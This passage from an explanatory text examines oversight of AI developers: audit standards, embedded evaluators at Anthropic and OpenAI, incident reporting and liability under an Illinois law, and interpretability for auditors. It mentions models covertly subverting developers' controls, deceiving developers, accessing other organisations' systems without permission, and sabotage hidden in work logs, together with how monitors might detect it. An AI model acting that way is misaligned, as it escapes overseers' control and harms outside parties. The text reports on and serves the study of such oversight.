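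The accord contains little that a certificate could refer to. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Two companies could each announce a successful assessment after very different tests. In *Schellman CEO*, whose headline describes a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is reasonable, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

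### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators can look for problems that an audit of paperwork would miss, but their independence was in doubt from the start.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could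 publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic soon gave at least one evaluator much stronger terms. On 15 October it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish.

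Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. Banks get whole teams of examiners, he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A bank also can't send its inspectors away, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

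OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
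| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activations | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

He considers the assessors credible and is glad the work is happening, but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, for instance, and can talk only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The Illinois auditors will do roughly that from 2028. OpenAI calls the current assessments a first phase and says they fulfil the White House accord.

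Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI fired three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Both were lead authors on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. But if employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, whatever the contract allows. The Illinois law addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process.

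### Incident reports and liability

Audits are meant to find problems before they do harm. Incident reporting and liability apply mostly after harm has occurred, and the failures they put on record become part of a reputation.

Under the Illinois Act, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer pays for the investigation, and a public agency reviews the report. The definition of an incident is narrow and would exclude even a thousand wrongly refused loans. It covers, for example, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

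The Senate's version also does little to help people judge developers by reputation. It exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summary will give only anonymised totals. This protects trade secrets and may encourage developers to report frankly, but the manager won't learn from the summary which developer had the incidents.

Publishing names also has a drawback: if customers just count incidents, they punish the companies that look hardest for them. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. A company that has disclosed nothing may be safer or may have looked less carefully.

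Liability makes the provider pay for harm directly, so it can deter a vendor that has no later business to lose. A court checks whether the defendant caused harm and usually whether it was at fault. But the injured person first has to find out about the harm and think it worth a lawsuit. Suppose a faulty credit model costs each of 10,000 applicants £200. The total harm is £2 million, but if only 1 in 100 applicants claims successfully, the vendor pays £20,000, a tenth of what it gained by lying in the earlier example. Few applicants would sue for £200 if it took as long as CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet. The Illinois Act doesn't help them either, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

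### Do auditors need explanations themselves?

An auditor doesn't need an explanation algorithm to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or to measure error rates, which requires only the system's outputs. Other claims are harder to settle this way. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that evaluations often can't accurately predict how a system will behave in the real world.

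Apollo's work at OpenAI includes assessing claims of this kind. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim depends on how much of a model's reasoning people can read. OpenAI has also brought in Goodfire to study models' internals.

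Tools for looking inside a model could help a small team decide which records to read. Suppose 20 of 100,000 records of a model's work contain an attempt at sabotage, and the auditors have time to read 500. If they choose at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰). If a tool selects the 500 and includes half of the attempts, they will see ten. They would learn much less if the tool found nothing, as with the monitoring of written reasoning.

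Explanations also need auditors. An auditor with access to a bank's model could take 300 of its refusal letters, correct the cited problem in each application, run the model again and count how often the score rises as the letter implies. If the bank had to publish the result, applicants would have a track record for the letters that they could use without understanding SHAP. The Illinois audits won't provide this record, since they cover only the developers of very large general-purpose models.
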